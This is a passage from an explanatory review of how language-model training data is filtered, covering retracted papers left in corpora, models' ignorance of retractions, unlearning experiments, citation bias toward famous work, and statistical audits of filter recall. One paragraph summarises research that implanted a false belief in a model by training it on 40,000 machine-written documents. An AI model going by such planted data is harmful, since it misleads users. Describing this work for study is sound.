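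The phrase is easy to search for, but a filter that dropped pages containing it would also drop the articles explaining that it is nonsense. If the filter missed some copies, the training text would then contain less evidence to counter them. Most errors, such as a wrong dose or a false cause, have no distinctive phrase to search for.

### Retracted papers in a training corpus

Retracted papers should be among the easiest errors to remove from training data, because retraction notices identify them by name. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for such papers in peS2o, the academic part of Dolma, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Gracia searched peS2o for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The corpus dates from 2023, so its developers could have looked up the retractions.

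The corpus contained about 12,200 of the retracted papers, or roughly one in three. The share was 48% in health and biology, and the figures imply about 17% for all other fields. Biomedicine's higher rate of open access may explain much of that gap. Nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction for 79% of the papers, an estimate based on a sample of 145, with a range of 72 to 85%.

Gracia also tallied the reasons in the retraction notices, which can give more than one:

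| Reason for retraction | Share of matched papers |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

The matching failed its first check, in which only 25 of 30 matches were correct. Gracia kept the rule, checked 150 new matches and found 145 correct. The estimate of 12,200 allows for that error rate.

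Six of the study's quality checks failed, including the one on retraction matching. Gracia tried to find later papers in peS2o that cite retracted work, but abandoned the attempt because the corpus contains almost no reference lists. Gracia then counted citations in OpenAlex instead, and 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. Gracia also tried to judge how those citing papers used the retracted results, but that attempt failed its check too.

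Gracia worked alone and used one AI model, Claude, to do all the reading and classification. Separate sessions of the same model checked the work, so they could have repeated its mistakes. A law student reviewed the legal examples and a few other items, but no person reviewed the rest. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool used in the study. However, Gracia wrote down the plan for each step in advance, reported the failures and published the data. The count of retracted papers is among the study's more dependable results because it depends mostly on matching titles, which other researchers can repeat.

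The count shows that nobody removed these papers, but it doesn't show that any filter favoured them. To test that, Gracia would have had to compare them with similar papers that had not been retracted. A developer could fairly easily add retraction labels to the corpus by copying them from OpenAlex, which already marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample.

### Whether models know which papers journals have retracted

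A model could still learn of a retraction from news reports or blogs. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this with 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of online attention, which made them the most likely to be discussed in the models' training data. Journals had retracted all of them by October 2023, at least nine months before that data ended. Thelwall gave three open models each paper's title and abstract, without web access, and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

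| Model | Correctly identified as retracted | Described as not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 12% | 88% |

All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted. Independent guesses at those rates would have overlapped on about 0.5 papers on average, so the models had learned something about these retractions. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, a reason that isn't in the journal's notice. When the models missed a retraction, they often replied that the title and abstract gave no sign of one, as if they had checked only the text they were given.

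The models rarely made the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction that hadn't happened. Given full articles from eight journals, two of them made 55 false claims of retraction in about 49,000 usable answers. But they wouldn't have been useful for finding errors directly. When Thelwall asked whether the same articles contained "clear errors" of method, Gemma reported them in at least 97% of articles in every journal, and GPT-OSS-120B in 58 to 95%. Thelwall checked 30 of the articles and found only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. A filter that dropped every paper with a reported error would have removed most of the good work too.

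All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better at both tasks. A model with web access can also look up a paper's status, but it may not do so. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes that tests of AI research systems include awareness of retractions.

### Whether a label is enough

Gracia's study also covered corrections to European Union law, which are useful for testing labels because both the wrong and the right wording are official texts. The EU publishes each correction as a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original unchanged. One directive's French text first required organisations to keep certain records for at least one year, and the corrigendum changed this to two years. In a legal training dataset, 95.5% of the 2,082 errors Gracia could test were still uncorrected.

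Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and asked five models to answer them without any documents. In 57% of the answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. When they gave one, it was the wrong one 45% of the time.

The models then saw both versions side by side and had to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever version came second. When each passage had its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, the models chose correctly 93% of the time. The four larger models were right at least 99% of the time, and the smallest 65%.

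The labelled version was an easy test because the labels nearly revealed the answer. The labels were also in the prompt, so the test doesn't show how a model would respond to labels in its training text. The study also doesn't show that the models' wrong answers came from the datasets Gracia examined. Gracia expected a model trained on legal text to prefer the uncorrected wording more often than the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred it slightly less often, in 53.0% of pairs compared with 54.6%, but the difference could easily be chance.

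### Keeping flawed work, and removing it later

Deleting every retracted paper would remove some sound research. A journal may retract a correct paper because its authors had already published it elsewhere, and a plagiarised passage is as accurate as its source. Even a paper with an error may contain good data or a useful method. Training on a paper together with its retraction notice could also teach a model what a convincing mistake looks like and how other researchers found it.

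Some evidence suggests that labelling documents by general quality works better than deleting the worst ones. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that training on a whole dataset, with each document tagged for quality, consistently gave better results than training on only the best part. Beyond about 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations, the model trained only on the best text got worse, apparently because it had seen the same documents too many times. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that adding more toxic text to a small model's training data made the model more toxic at first but made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Neither experiment used retracted research, and false results are harder to recognise than rude language.

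Labels may be less effective against plausible falsehoods. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents that all supported one false claim, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used the claim in related tasks, and usually kept defending it after the researchers warned it that its training had included false information. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up less well under scrutiny. The researchers gave the warning in the prompt, after training, and one retracted paper has far less influence than 40,000 documents that agree. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a one-line retraction label would be enough. A full explanation of the error might work better, though nobody has tested this on research papers.

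A label also can't help when the retraction comes after training. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make trained models forget claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims, trained the models to forget the answers to one set, and tested them on both. The table shows two of their results, with accuracy on MMLU as a check on general knowledge.

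| Model | Correct on the questions used for forgetting | Correct on the other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 88% | 85% | 59% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after | 45% | 78% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, after, with another method | 33% | 13% | 51% |

(The high starting scores don't show how often models absorb retracted claims, because the researchers used OLMo's own answers to select the questions.)

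OLMo still gave about half of the answers it had been trained to forget, and could answer most of the other questions about the same claims. Llama lost more of the claims, but also a good deal of unrelated knowledge. Its accuracy on questions about papers that the retracted ones cited fell from 84% to 66%.

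## What models learn about a field from filtered text

A paper can pass every filter and still have almost no effect on the model, because training on a document once changes the model's parameters only slightly. Textbooks, lecture notes, blog posts and hundreds of later papers restate a famous result in different words, so the model trains on it many times. An overlooked result may appear only in the original paper, and a model may be unable to reproduce that paper's argument even after training on it.

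Filtering widens the gap in coverage between widely and rarely discussed results, even when the filter is unbiased. Suppose a filter keeps a random 10% of documents. If 2,000 documents discuss a result, about 200 of them will remain. If only five discuss it, there is a 59% chance that none will remain.

### How recall rises with citations

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without web access, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked the 100 suggestions by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

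For 81 of the real papers, Niimi compared the model's record with the true one by measuring the similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means identical. The best-fitting line was

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

This gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. The scale is lenient, since one record scored 0.80 even though its co-authors, journal, volume and page numbers were invented.

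Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of citations, and it rises fastest at about 90 citations. The least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records had 1,248 citations, and Niimi concludes that the model has memorised papers above that level almost word for word. This threshold is rough, because the model still made mistakes about much more famous papers, including the wrong year and venue for one with 12,218 citations.

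Among the partly correct records, the model began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only at about 1,000 citations. Whether it got the year right had no relation to citations. Niimi attributes the pattern to people mentioning titles and first authors in many places but giving the other details mostly in reference lists. The pattern is useful evidence for the effect of repetition, because a paper's merit and fame are the same for all its details. But a title is also easier to guess from the topic than a journal is.

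The comparison between papers is weaker evidence. Niimi used citation counts as a proxy for how often each paper appeared in GPT-4.1's training text, which OpenAI doesn't publish. The data also included only papers the model suggested, so any it couldn't recall at all were left out. Niimi cites more direct evidence from Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models answer factual questions more accurately when the training corpus contains more relevant documents.

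A model can also learn a paper's ideas without being able to recall details such as who published it, just as many researchers used principal component analysis without citing Pearson's 1901 paper. For a neglected paper, this can happen only if other people have restated its ideas.

### The references that models suggest

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without web access for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral, and most were smaller versions in their model families. Naser requested the most important and influential papers on a topic in some prompts, and the most significant advances since 2020 in others.

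The models gave 69,557 references. Naser searched for each one in three scholarly databases and found a confident match for 40,529. The table shows results for six of the models. Its last two columns cover only the matched references.

| Model | References given | No confident match | Open access | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11% | 92% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23% | 90% | 1,132 |
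| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45% | 78% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47% | 78% | 359 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 49% | 83% | 743 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 57% | 77% | 362 |

Naser compares these figures with an open-access share of 50 to 55% for the literature as a whole and median citation counts of 50 to 100 in the four fields. The figures for all ten models are well above both baselines, but Naser gives no source for either. The citation baseline looks high for whole fields, since 36% of the Web of Science papers in Ke and colleagues' records had no citations. The true gap in citations may therefore be larger.

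The prompts explain part of the gap, because asking for influential papers is close to asking for highly cited ones. In another set of prompts, Naser gave the models a list of papers and asked them to choose five. The totals probably include these choices, because the overall share of unmatched references, 42%, is lower than the share for either kind of open request (55% and 74%). If so, any bias in the supplied lists would also affect the results.

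Counting only verified references also selects for famous papers, since models reproduce their details more accurately. Suppose a model suggests 100 famous papers and 100 obscure ones, and 95 of the famous references and 40 of the obscure ones are accurate enough to verify. Famous papers are then half of the suggestions but about 70% of the verified references.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the models with the most unmatched references would have the strongest preference for famous papers, but Naser found roughly the opposite. GPT-5-mini had the fewest unmatched references and one of the highest median citation counts. It also gave at most about half as many references as the models outside the GPT-5 family, so it may have left out papers whose details it couldn't reproduce.

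Naser's method for catching invented references could make the problem worse. Only 16.5% of the titles suggested by a single model were real, compared with 95.6% of those suggested by at least three. Keeping only the references that several models suggest would remove most of the invented ones, but probably also many real papers that only one model suggested.

Other studies found similar preferences in larger models. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest references for papers from four AI conferences, published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 favoured highly cited work even more than the human authors did. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025) found the same preference in GPT-4o across many fields. In *Structurally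 Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reference lists for 10,000 papers with the originals. The two kinds of list formed similar citation networks, but software could tell them apart by the titles and abstracts of the papers they cited.

In an earlier study that seems to disagree, *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, Tian, Liu and Bu (2024) found that models' recommendations in machine learning and related subjects had fewer citations than the subjects' classic papers. But they had chosen the classics partly by citation count, and they could not have detected a preference for obscure work because they treated any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false.

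### Filling in missing citations

A fairer comparison gives models and human authors the same task. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed one citing sentence at a time. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, received the sentences before and after the gap and suggested as many papers as the author had cited. The 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised their citations.

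For most kinds of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors chose. The gap was widest for citations that supported the paper's own argument. It was much narrower for citations that contrasted with that argument, where two of the models chose slightly less-cited papers than the authors did.

Liu and colleagues matched between 40% and 82% of each model's suggestions to a database, compared with 87% of the authors' references. They repeated the analysis on the 12,556 passages for which every model had at least one match, and the pattern held. This removes differences in which passages the models could complete, but not the bias from counting only matched papers. Another model with web search checked 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles and found that 72 referred to real works, 51 of them under a wrong title. Requiring a database match therefore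 excludes some real papers for which a model gives the wrong title.

Human citation choices also reflect factors other than merit. Among the citations the researchers could trace through a network of co-authors, 7 to 10% of those chosen by human authors went to their own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with 0.5 to 1.6% of those chosen by the models. Human authors therefore cite some little-known papers because they know the people who wrote them, which may explain part of the gap between human and model citations, rather than better judgement.

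### Choosing between papers when their status is hidden

All these tests mix a model's ability to recall a paper with its preference for citing it. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for recall by showing models the papers. The researchers collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a method of training one model to imitate another. Each paper had 50 to 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, assigned years at random and hid the journals and citation counts.

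Researchers asked eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write 120 short reviews or position pieces each. Every prompt showed 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and the model could cite at most ten of them. Each paper therefore appeared in about 30 prompts per model. For comparison, the researchers simulated a null model that chose the same number of papers at random from the same 30.

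Eight experts did the selection task for 53 of the prompts. The table shows the share of citations that went to the 12 most-cited papers, a tenth of the collection.

| Who chose | Prompts | Share going to the top 12 papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 120 | 23.3–30.2% | 2–20 |
| Null model | 120 | 15.6% | 0 |
| Eleven models | 53 | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Experts | 53 | 18.9% | 2 |
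| Null model | 53 | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the top of the range, citing each of the 12 papers it cited most about 30 times, or nearly every time they appeared in a prompt. Every model also left at least two papers uncited across all 120 prompts. Under random choice, a given paper has a one in four chance of appearing in a prompt and a one in three chance of then being among the ten chosen, so the probability that it is never cited is (11/12)<sup>120</sup>, or about 3 in 100,000.

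The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. Each model's preference score for a paper was how often the model cited the paper when it appeared, minus the rate expected from random choice. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. A single underlying ranking accounted for 68 to 73% of the variation across models. Combining all 11 models equally removed only 28% of the excess agreement between reading lists, and the best weighted combination removed 45%.

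The models' preference depended on the content of the abstracts. They still preferred the same titles and abstracts when the researchers paired them with different invented authors and years. Rewording every abstract without changing its meaning hardly affected GPT-5 mini's choices. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work such as object detection or speech.

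The invented surnames and years, though irrelevant, explained only about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of that came from the surnames. In a different experiment, *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) found that GPT-4o selected papers with male authors' names more often than identical papers with female names, but not when the list had equal numbers of male and female names.

The comparison with experts isn't decisive. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, although leaving that person out didn't change the result. More importantly, the experts' choices were almost indistinguishable from random ones. A reader who could reliably recognise the best papers would, like the models, have a stable preference and leave the weakest papers uncited. The experiment shows that the models share a preference the experts don't, but nobody judged whether the papers the models favoured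 were better.

### Separating four possible causes

A model's answers might leave out a strong but little-known paper for any of four reasons. Developers may not have collected the paper, a filter may have dropped it, or its contents may have appeared too rarely in the corpus for the model to learn them. Or the cause may be later training, in which developers use example answers and ratings to change how a pretrained model responds.

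Suppose developers collect half of a field's strong obscure papers, their filter keeps 30% of those, and the model can explain the main argument of 20% of those kept. The model can then explain 3% of the field's strong obscure papers. Full access to the literature would raise this to 6%, a perfect filter to 10% and perfect recall to 15%. An audit of the model's answers can estimate the 3%, but it can't show which of the three steps loses the most.

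| Study | What it keeps the same | Causes it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Niimi | The paper, when comparing details of one record | All four, when comparing papers |
| Naser | The topic and wording of the request | All four |
| Liu and colleagues | The passage that needs a citation | All four |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Which papers the model sees and what it sees about their status | The origins of the preference |

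Naser's open-access figures could reflect both which papers were collected and how often other documents mention them. A closed paper's full text is less likely to be in the pool. Piwowar and colleagues also found that open papers receive more citations than expected for their field and year, so other documents probably mention them more often. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to compare open and closed papers from the same field and year with similar citation counts.

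None of these four studies isolates the effect of filtering. The companies behind the commercial models don't publish the documents they rejected, so an outsider can't tell whether a model fails to recall a paper because a filter dropped it or because the corpus mentioned it only once. Researchers could investigate this with an open model whose training text is published both before and after filtering.

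Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the causes, because a model given an abstract doesn't need to recall the paper. They leave open whether the shared preference comes from memory of which papers the field cites or from judgements about content that the models reach in similar ways. Their abstracts were real, so a model might recognise a paper from its ideas even after rewording.

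Another of their tests gives some support to the first explanation. They ran the task for 11 more rounds with eight of the models, adding each model's own writing to its pool of papers. The models' preferences correlated 0.68 on the real papers but only 0.20 on the model-written ones, which could not have been in any model's training data. We would expect this if the models had learned the real papers' reputations. But the real papers may also differ from one another in more obvious ways, which would make agreement easier.

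The agreement between models from different companies is weak evidence against later training as the main cause of their preferences. Preferences correlated between 0.63 and 0.70 across companies, after correction for noise, and between 0.77 and 0.83 within them. If each company's later training had created its models' preferences, the difference would probably be larger, unless the companies train their models in similar ways. Running the task on the same model before and after that training would be a better test.

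The strongest evidence about causes would come from comparing models that differ only in their training text. In an experiment with false claims, Slocum and colleagues showed that training on thousands of documents that agree on a claim can cause a model to repeat and defend it. The experiments by Laï-king and Paroubek and by Li and colleagues changed which papers a model trained on, but mostly measured language skills and general benchmark scores. None of the three experiments withheld a class of strong papers and then tested the model on their contents.

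Researchers could test how repetition affects what a model learns by starting with several thousand sound papers that few people have cited. They could randomly leave some out of the corpus, include others once, and include the rest in 10 or 100 different wordings, which would separate the effect of repetition from that of a paper's fame and merit. They would then ask the resulting models about each paper's argument, before and after later training. A second version could remove only the papers that a quality classifier rejects and keep everything else the same.

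### Whether newer models and search tools close the gap

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show steady improvement. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini but tended to cite better-known papers and more open-access ones. The share of unmatched references fell from 45% to 11%, while the median citation count of the matched ones rose from 743 to 1,036 and the open-access share rose from 78% to 92%. Anthropic's small models changed in the opposite direction. From Claude Haiku 3.5 to 4.5, unmatched references rose from 49% to 57% and the median citation count fell by half.

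In Alemohammad and colleagues' test, more capable models didn't make more varied choices. The older and smaller models were generally closest to random choice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 28.8% of its citations to its top 12 papers and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 27.1%. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than all of these and may behave differently.

Search tools should help more with recall, because they let a model read papers it never saw in training. They don't remove the preference that Alemohammad and colleagues measured, because the models in that study were given every abstract. But that result depended on limiting the models to ten citations. In trial runs without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Someone who asks a search tool for a long list may therefore see much less of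 this bias than someone who asks for the ten best papers.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of their missing citations. About 10% of the model's sentences contrasted the cited work with the paper's own, the same as without search. In that sample, 33% of the original authors' sentences did so. Liu and colleagues did not report whether search led the model to less-cited papers, but they cite research suggesting that search systems still rely on what the model learned in training, which could affect which papers those systems look for.

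A search tool must also be able to read the papers it finds. In Lau and Golder's test, tools limited to open papers missed most of the relevant studies. For a closed paper with few citations, search may return only a title and abstract, and the model won't have learned the argument elsewhere.

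## Measuring what a filter lost and correcting it

Measuring how much strong work a filter loses requires reading a random sample of the papers it rejected. Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search millions of company documents for evidence, and statisticians have worked out how to use samples to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that such a search finds. None of the filter studies described so far used this method on research papers, but it would need few changes to work there.

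### An audit by expert readers

The auditors should define merit in writing before anyone sees a paper. In history, for example, a paper might count as strong if its argument is sound and a specialist would still advise a graduate student to read it. Experts should judge soundness and importance separately, because a paper can have one without the other. Without a written definition, they may start rewarding polish, as the filter does.

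The auditors then freeze the pool and the filter. They should divide the pool by subfield, age, language and citation level, draw random samples of kept and rejected papers from every group, and scale each result up to the group's size. Without these groups, the sample might contain no uncited papers from the 1970s. Grouping by language matters because, as *MuRating* (2025) points out, developers have built model-based selection almost entirely for English and have not explicitly validated it for other languages.

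Dividing a sample into too many groups leaves too few papers in each for a reliable estimate. A sample of 400 rejected papers spread evenly over ten subfields has 40 from each. If 3% of the rejected papers in each subfield are strong, the sample from any one subfield has about a 30% chance of containing none. Auditors who want separate figures would do better to choose two or three subfields and sample those heavily.

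The experts get copies without authors, affiliations, journals, citation counts or the filter's decision, all in the same layout. The year should stay so that experts don't mark down a 1975 paper for missing later work. Some experts will still recognise papers, and they should report this so that the auditors can check whether those papers got higher ratings.

At least three specialists should rate each paper independently, with kept and rejected papers mixed together. The sample must include difficult cases. For *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate web text on 14 criteria and compared its ratings with those of five people on 20 documents. Its ratings matched the majority's more than 95% of the time, but ten of the documents were clearly good and ten clearly poor, so the test left out the documents in between, where a filter makes most of its close decisions. Peng and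 colleagues call their check subjective and hope others will develop a more rigorous one.

### Estimating recall from two samples

If a filter keeps *K* papers and rejects *R*, and experts judge shares *p*<sub>K</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> of the two samples to be strong, the estimate is

recall = *K* *p*<sub>K</sub> / (*K* *p*<sub>K</sub> + *R* *p*<sub>R</sub>).

Suppose a filter keeps 1 million of 10 million papers. Experts read 400 kept papers and find 80 strong ones (20%), which implies about 200,000 strong papers among the 1 million kept. They read 400 rejected papers and find 12 strong ones (3%), which implies about 270,000 among the 9 million rejected. Recall is 200,000 / 470,000, or 43%. Keeping a million papers at random would give a recall of about 10%, so the filter is much better than chance, but it still loses more strong papers than it keeps.

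The result depends heavily on those 12 papers. A 95% confidence interval for the rejected sample is 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 155,000 to 465,000 lost papers, which puts recall between about 30% and 56%. Webber tested nine ways to calculate a confidence interval for recall in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) and recommends one that allows for uncertainty in both samples. That method gives a range of about 30% to 58% here.

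Reading more rejected papers and fewer kept ones would help a little. Webber found that drawing 80% of the sample from the rejected documents works well in most situations. With 160 kept and 640 rejected papers, the range would typically shrink from 28 percentage points to about 26. Narrowing it to 10 points would take roughly 5,500 papers.

Early legal reviews often sampled 2,399 of the unreviewed documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of this size estimates the share of relevant documents to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In a pile of 9 million papers, 2 points is 180,000 papers, nearly as many as all the strong ones the filter kept. The margin is smaller when strong papers are rare, but at a rate of 3% it is still about 0.7 points, or roughly 60,000 papers.

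### How the estimate can mislead

Small samples tend to overestimate a filter's recall. If 3% of rejected papers are strong, a sample of 50 has a 22% chance of containing none, and estimated recall would then be 100%. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but samples of 100 kept and 100 rejected documents give an average estimate of 31%. Webber warns that developers who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to sample less.

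Repeated testing has a similar effect. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes legal teams that sample the unreviewed documents, add the sample to the training data if the test fails, and try again until a test passes. Each retry gives a poor filter another chance to pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Auditors should fix the number of tests in advance and draw a new sample after each change to the filter.

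Mistakes by the experts matter even more, and can make the filter look worse than it is. Suppose the experts recognise every strong paper but also call 2% of weak papers strong. Then about eight of the 12 papers they called strong in the rejected sample are actually weak. Correcting both samples for this error raises the estimated recall from 43% to 67%. The effect is so large because weak papers vastly outnumber strong ones among the rejects. A second panel should therefore reread every paper that the first called strong, mixed with some that the first called weak so that the new readers can't guess the earlier verdict.

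To find strong work that never reached the pool, auditors would have to sample works from a library catalogue or specialist bibliography and rate the missing ones in the same way.

### Cheaper tests

An auditor could score 35 works that scholars recognised late, such as Pearson's 1901 paper, after hiding them among ordinary papers from the same fields and years, much as *Gaperon* hid benchmark questions among web pages. If the filter kept 15 of the 35, recall for such works would be between about 28% and 59%.

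That range is about as wide as the expert audit's, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But the list contains only work that somebody eventually rediscovered. The vocabulary of a rediscovered work may also have spread into textbooks and encyclopedias, and so into the reference set. The filter could then score that work higher than an equally good paper that everyone forgot. Errors in old scans could instead lower the scores.

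Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting method, which tests whether style caused a rejection, would be more informative on papers that experts had already judged strong. If a rejected paper passes after a model rewrites it in the style of the reference set without changing its argument, the filter had penalised its style. The test would not detect papers rejected for their subject, because rewriting doesn't change the subject. An expert would also have to compare the two versions, because a model can easily simplify a difficult argument while tidying the prose.

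Matched comparisons can reveal whether a filter favors highly cited papers. An auditor pairs each little-cited paper with a highly cited one of the same field, year and length, then compares how often the filter keeps papers from each group. Unless experts have rated the papers, a gap might reflect differences in merit. The comparison also shows no gap if the filter rejects strong papers equally often in both groups, so that loss goes unnoticed.

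The most direct test of what a model loses is to train small models with and without the rejected papers. An auditor could split a list of strong works by classifier score, as Nait Saada and colleagues did with a reference set, and check whether filtering makes the low-scoring works harder to predict. An auditor who relied on benchmarks alone could miss the damage. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised average benchmark accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2% but worsened perplexity on held-out text from 12.1 to 14.7.

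Small models mostly learn vocabulary and style, though, so finding no difference would prove little. In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for the training mix that would most improve a 350-million-parameter model on the humanities questions in MMLU. The model scored 29.6%, while guessing would give 25%. A score that close to chance can't show whether a few thousand philosophy papers were missing from the training text.

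### Matching the correction to the loss

The right correction depends on which strong papers are missing:

| What the auditors find | Possible correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Losses just below the threshold everywhere | A looser threshold, or lower weights in place of removal | More computation and more weak papers |
| Low scores for an unfamiliar style | More reference sets or several classifiers | More scoring and more weak papers |
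| Much heavier losses in one subfield | Scores or quotas within subfields | Weak papers where a subfield has few strong ones |
| Losses with no clear pattern | A random share of rejects | Mostly weak papers |
| Strong papers missing from the pool | Licences or scanning | Fees, staff time and transcription errors |
| Retracted papers in the corpus | Retraction labels | Little, but undiscovered errors remain |

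Developers have tested several of these changes, but they almost always judged the results by benchmark scores. None of the experiments below counted how many strong papers a correction recovered.

### Several classifiers and several criteria

Widely used classifiers choose very different documents. In Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* paper, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers on the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated highly, both rated only 10% highly.

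Su and colleagues scored documents with three classifiers and used each document's highest score. This put 25% of the tokens in the high-quality group, compared with 9 to 14% for each classifier alone. Models trained on the larger group averaged 59.4 on ten benchmarks, slightly better than the 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on a single classifier's selection. They report a recall of around 10% for FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM, but this is only the share of text that each selects. The actual recall is unknown because nobody had independently identified the good documents.

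In the audit example, suppose a second filter also keeps a million papers, 200,000 of them strong, and its errors are unrelated to the first filter's. The auditors could combine the two in different ways, or add random rejects:

| Papers kept | Total | Strong papers | Recall | Share that is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter's choices | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 43% | 20% |
| Chosen by either filter | 1,850,000 | 315,000 | 67% | 17% |
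| Chosen by both filters | 150,000 | 85,000 | 18% | 56% |
| First filter's choices plus 5% of its rejects at random | 1,450,000 | 213,500 | 45% | 15% |

Accepting papers that pass either filter recovers 115,000 strong papers and lowers average quality only slightly. Real filters select for some of the same traits, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

*Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports that mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, and that whenever the developers tried to make a single fast classifier find more technical pages, it also let in far more irrelevant ones. They instead pooled pages that several research groups had selected with different filters, which gave them 230 million pages.

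Cleaning rules can undo some of this work. Su and colleagues found that their usual rules removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu rated highly. When they applied the rules only to lower-rated text, a model's MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, while its average on the other benchmarks hardly changed. This correction has little downside, but it can't restore a paper that the rules remove if the classifier also scores it low.

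Other developers combine scores for different qualities. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, used 25 scores, including educational value, depth of reasoning, readability and simple counts of words. They tried random weights for the scores, trained 256 tiny models on the resulting selections, and fitted a formula to predict which weights would work best. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on data selected in several ways:

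| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.78% |
| Plain average of 25 scores | 44.65% |
| Must pass all four of the team's own scores | 45.17% |
| Best single score, educational value | 46.16% |
| Weighted sum of 25 scores | 47.01% |

The unweighted average did worse than the best single score, so adding criteria helps only if someone weights them well. Requiring a pass on every criterion is especially likely to reject unusual work. If a strong paper has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 41% chance of passing them all.

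*Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) argues that correlations between quality criteria bias the combined score and make the selection less diverse. If three of four criteria reward textbook prose, for example, the combined score counts that style three times. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small language model, says that content labels predicted quality much better than format labels, and that a 0-to-9 scale worked better than a yes-or-no label.

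Separate scores can also reveal faults that a single score hides. *propella-1* (2026) labelled 10,000 documents from each of the five quality levels in Nemotron-CC and found text with commercial bias, little information or missing parts even in the highest level. A developer could search the lower levels for strong documents in the same way. Still, none of Zhuang and colleagues' 25 scores measures whether a document's claims are true, and the weights are chosen to lower prediction error on general text, so neither the scores nor the weights help an obscure but sound paper.

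### Scores and quotas within subfields

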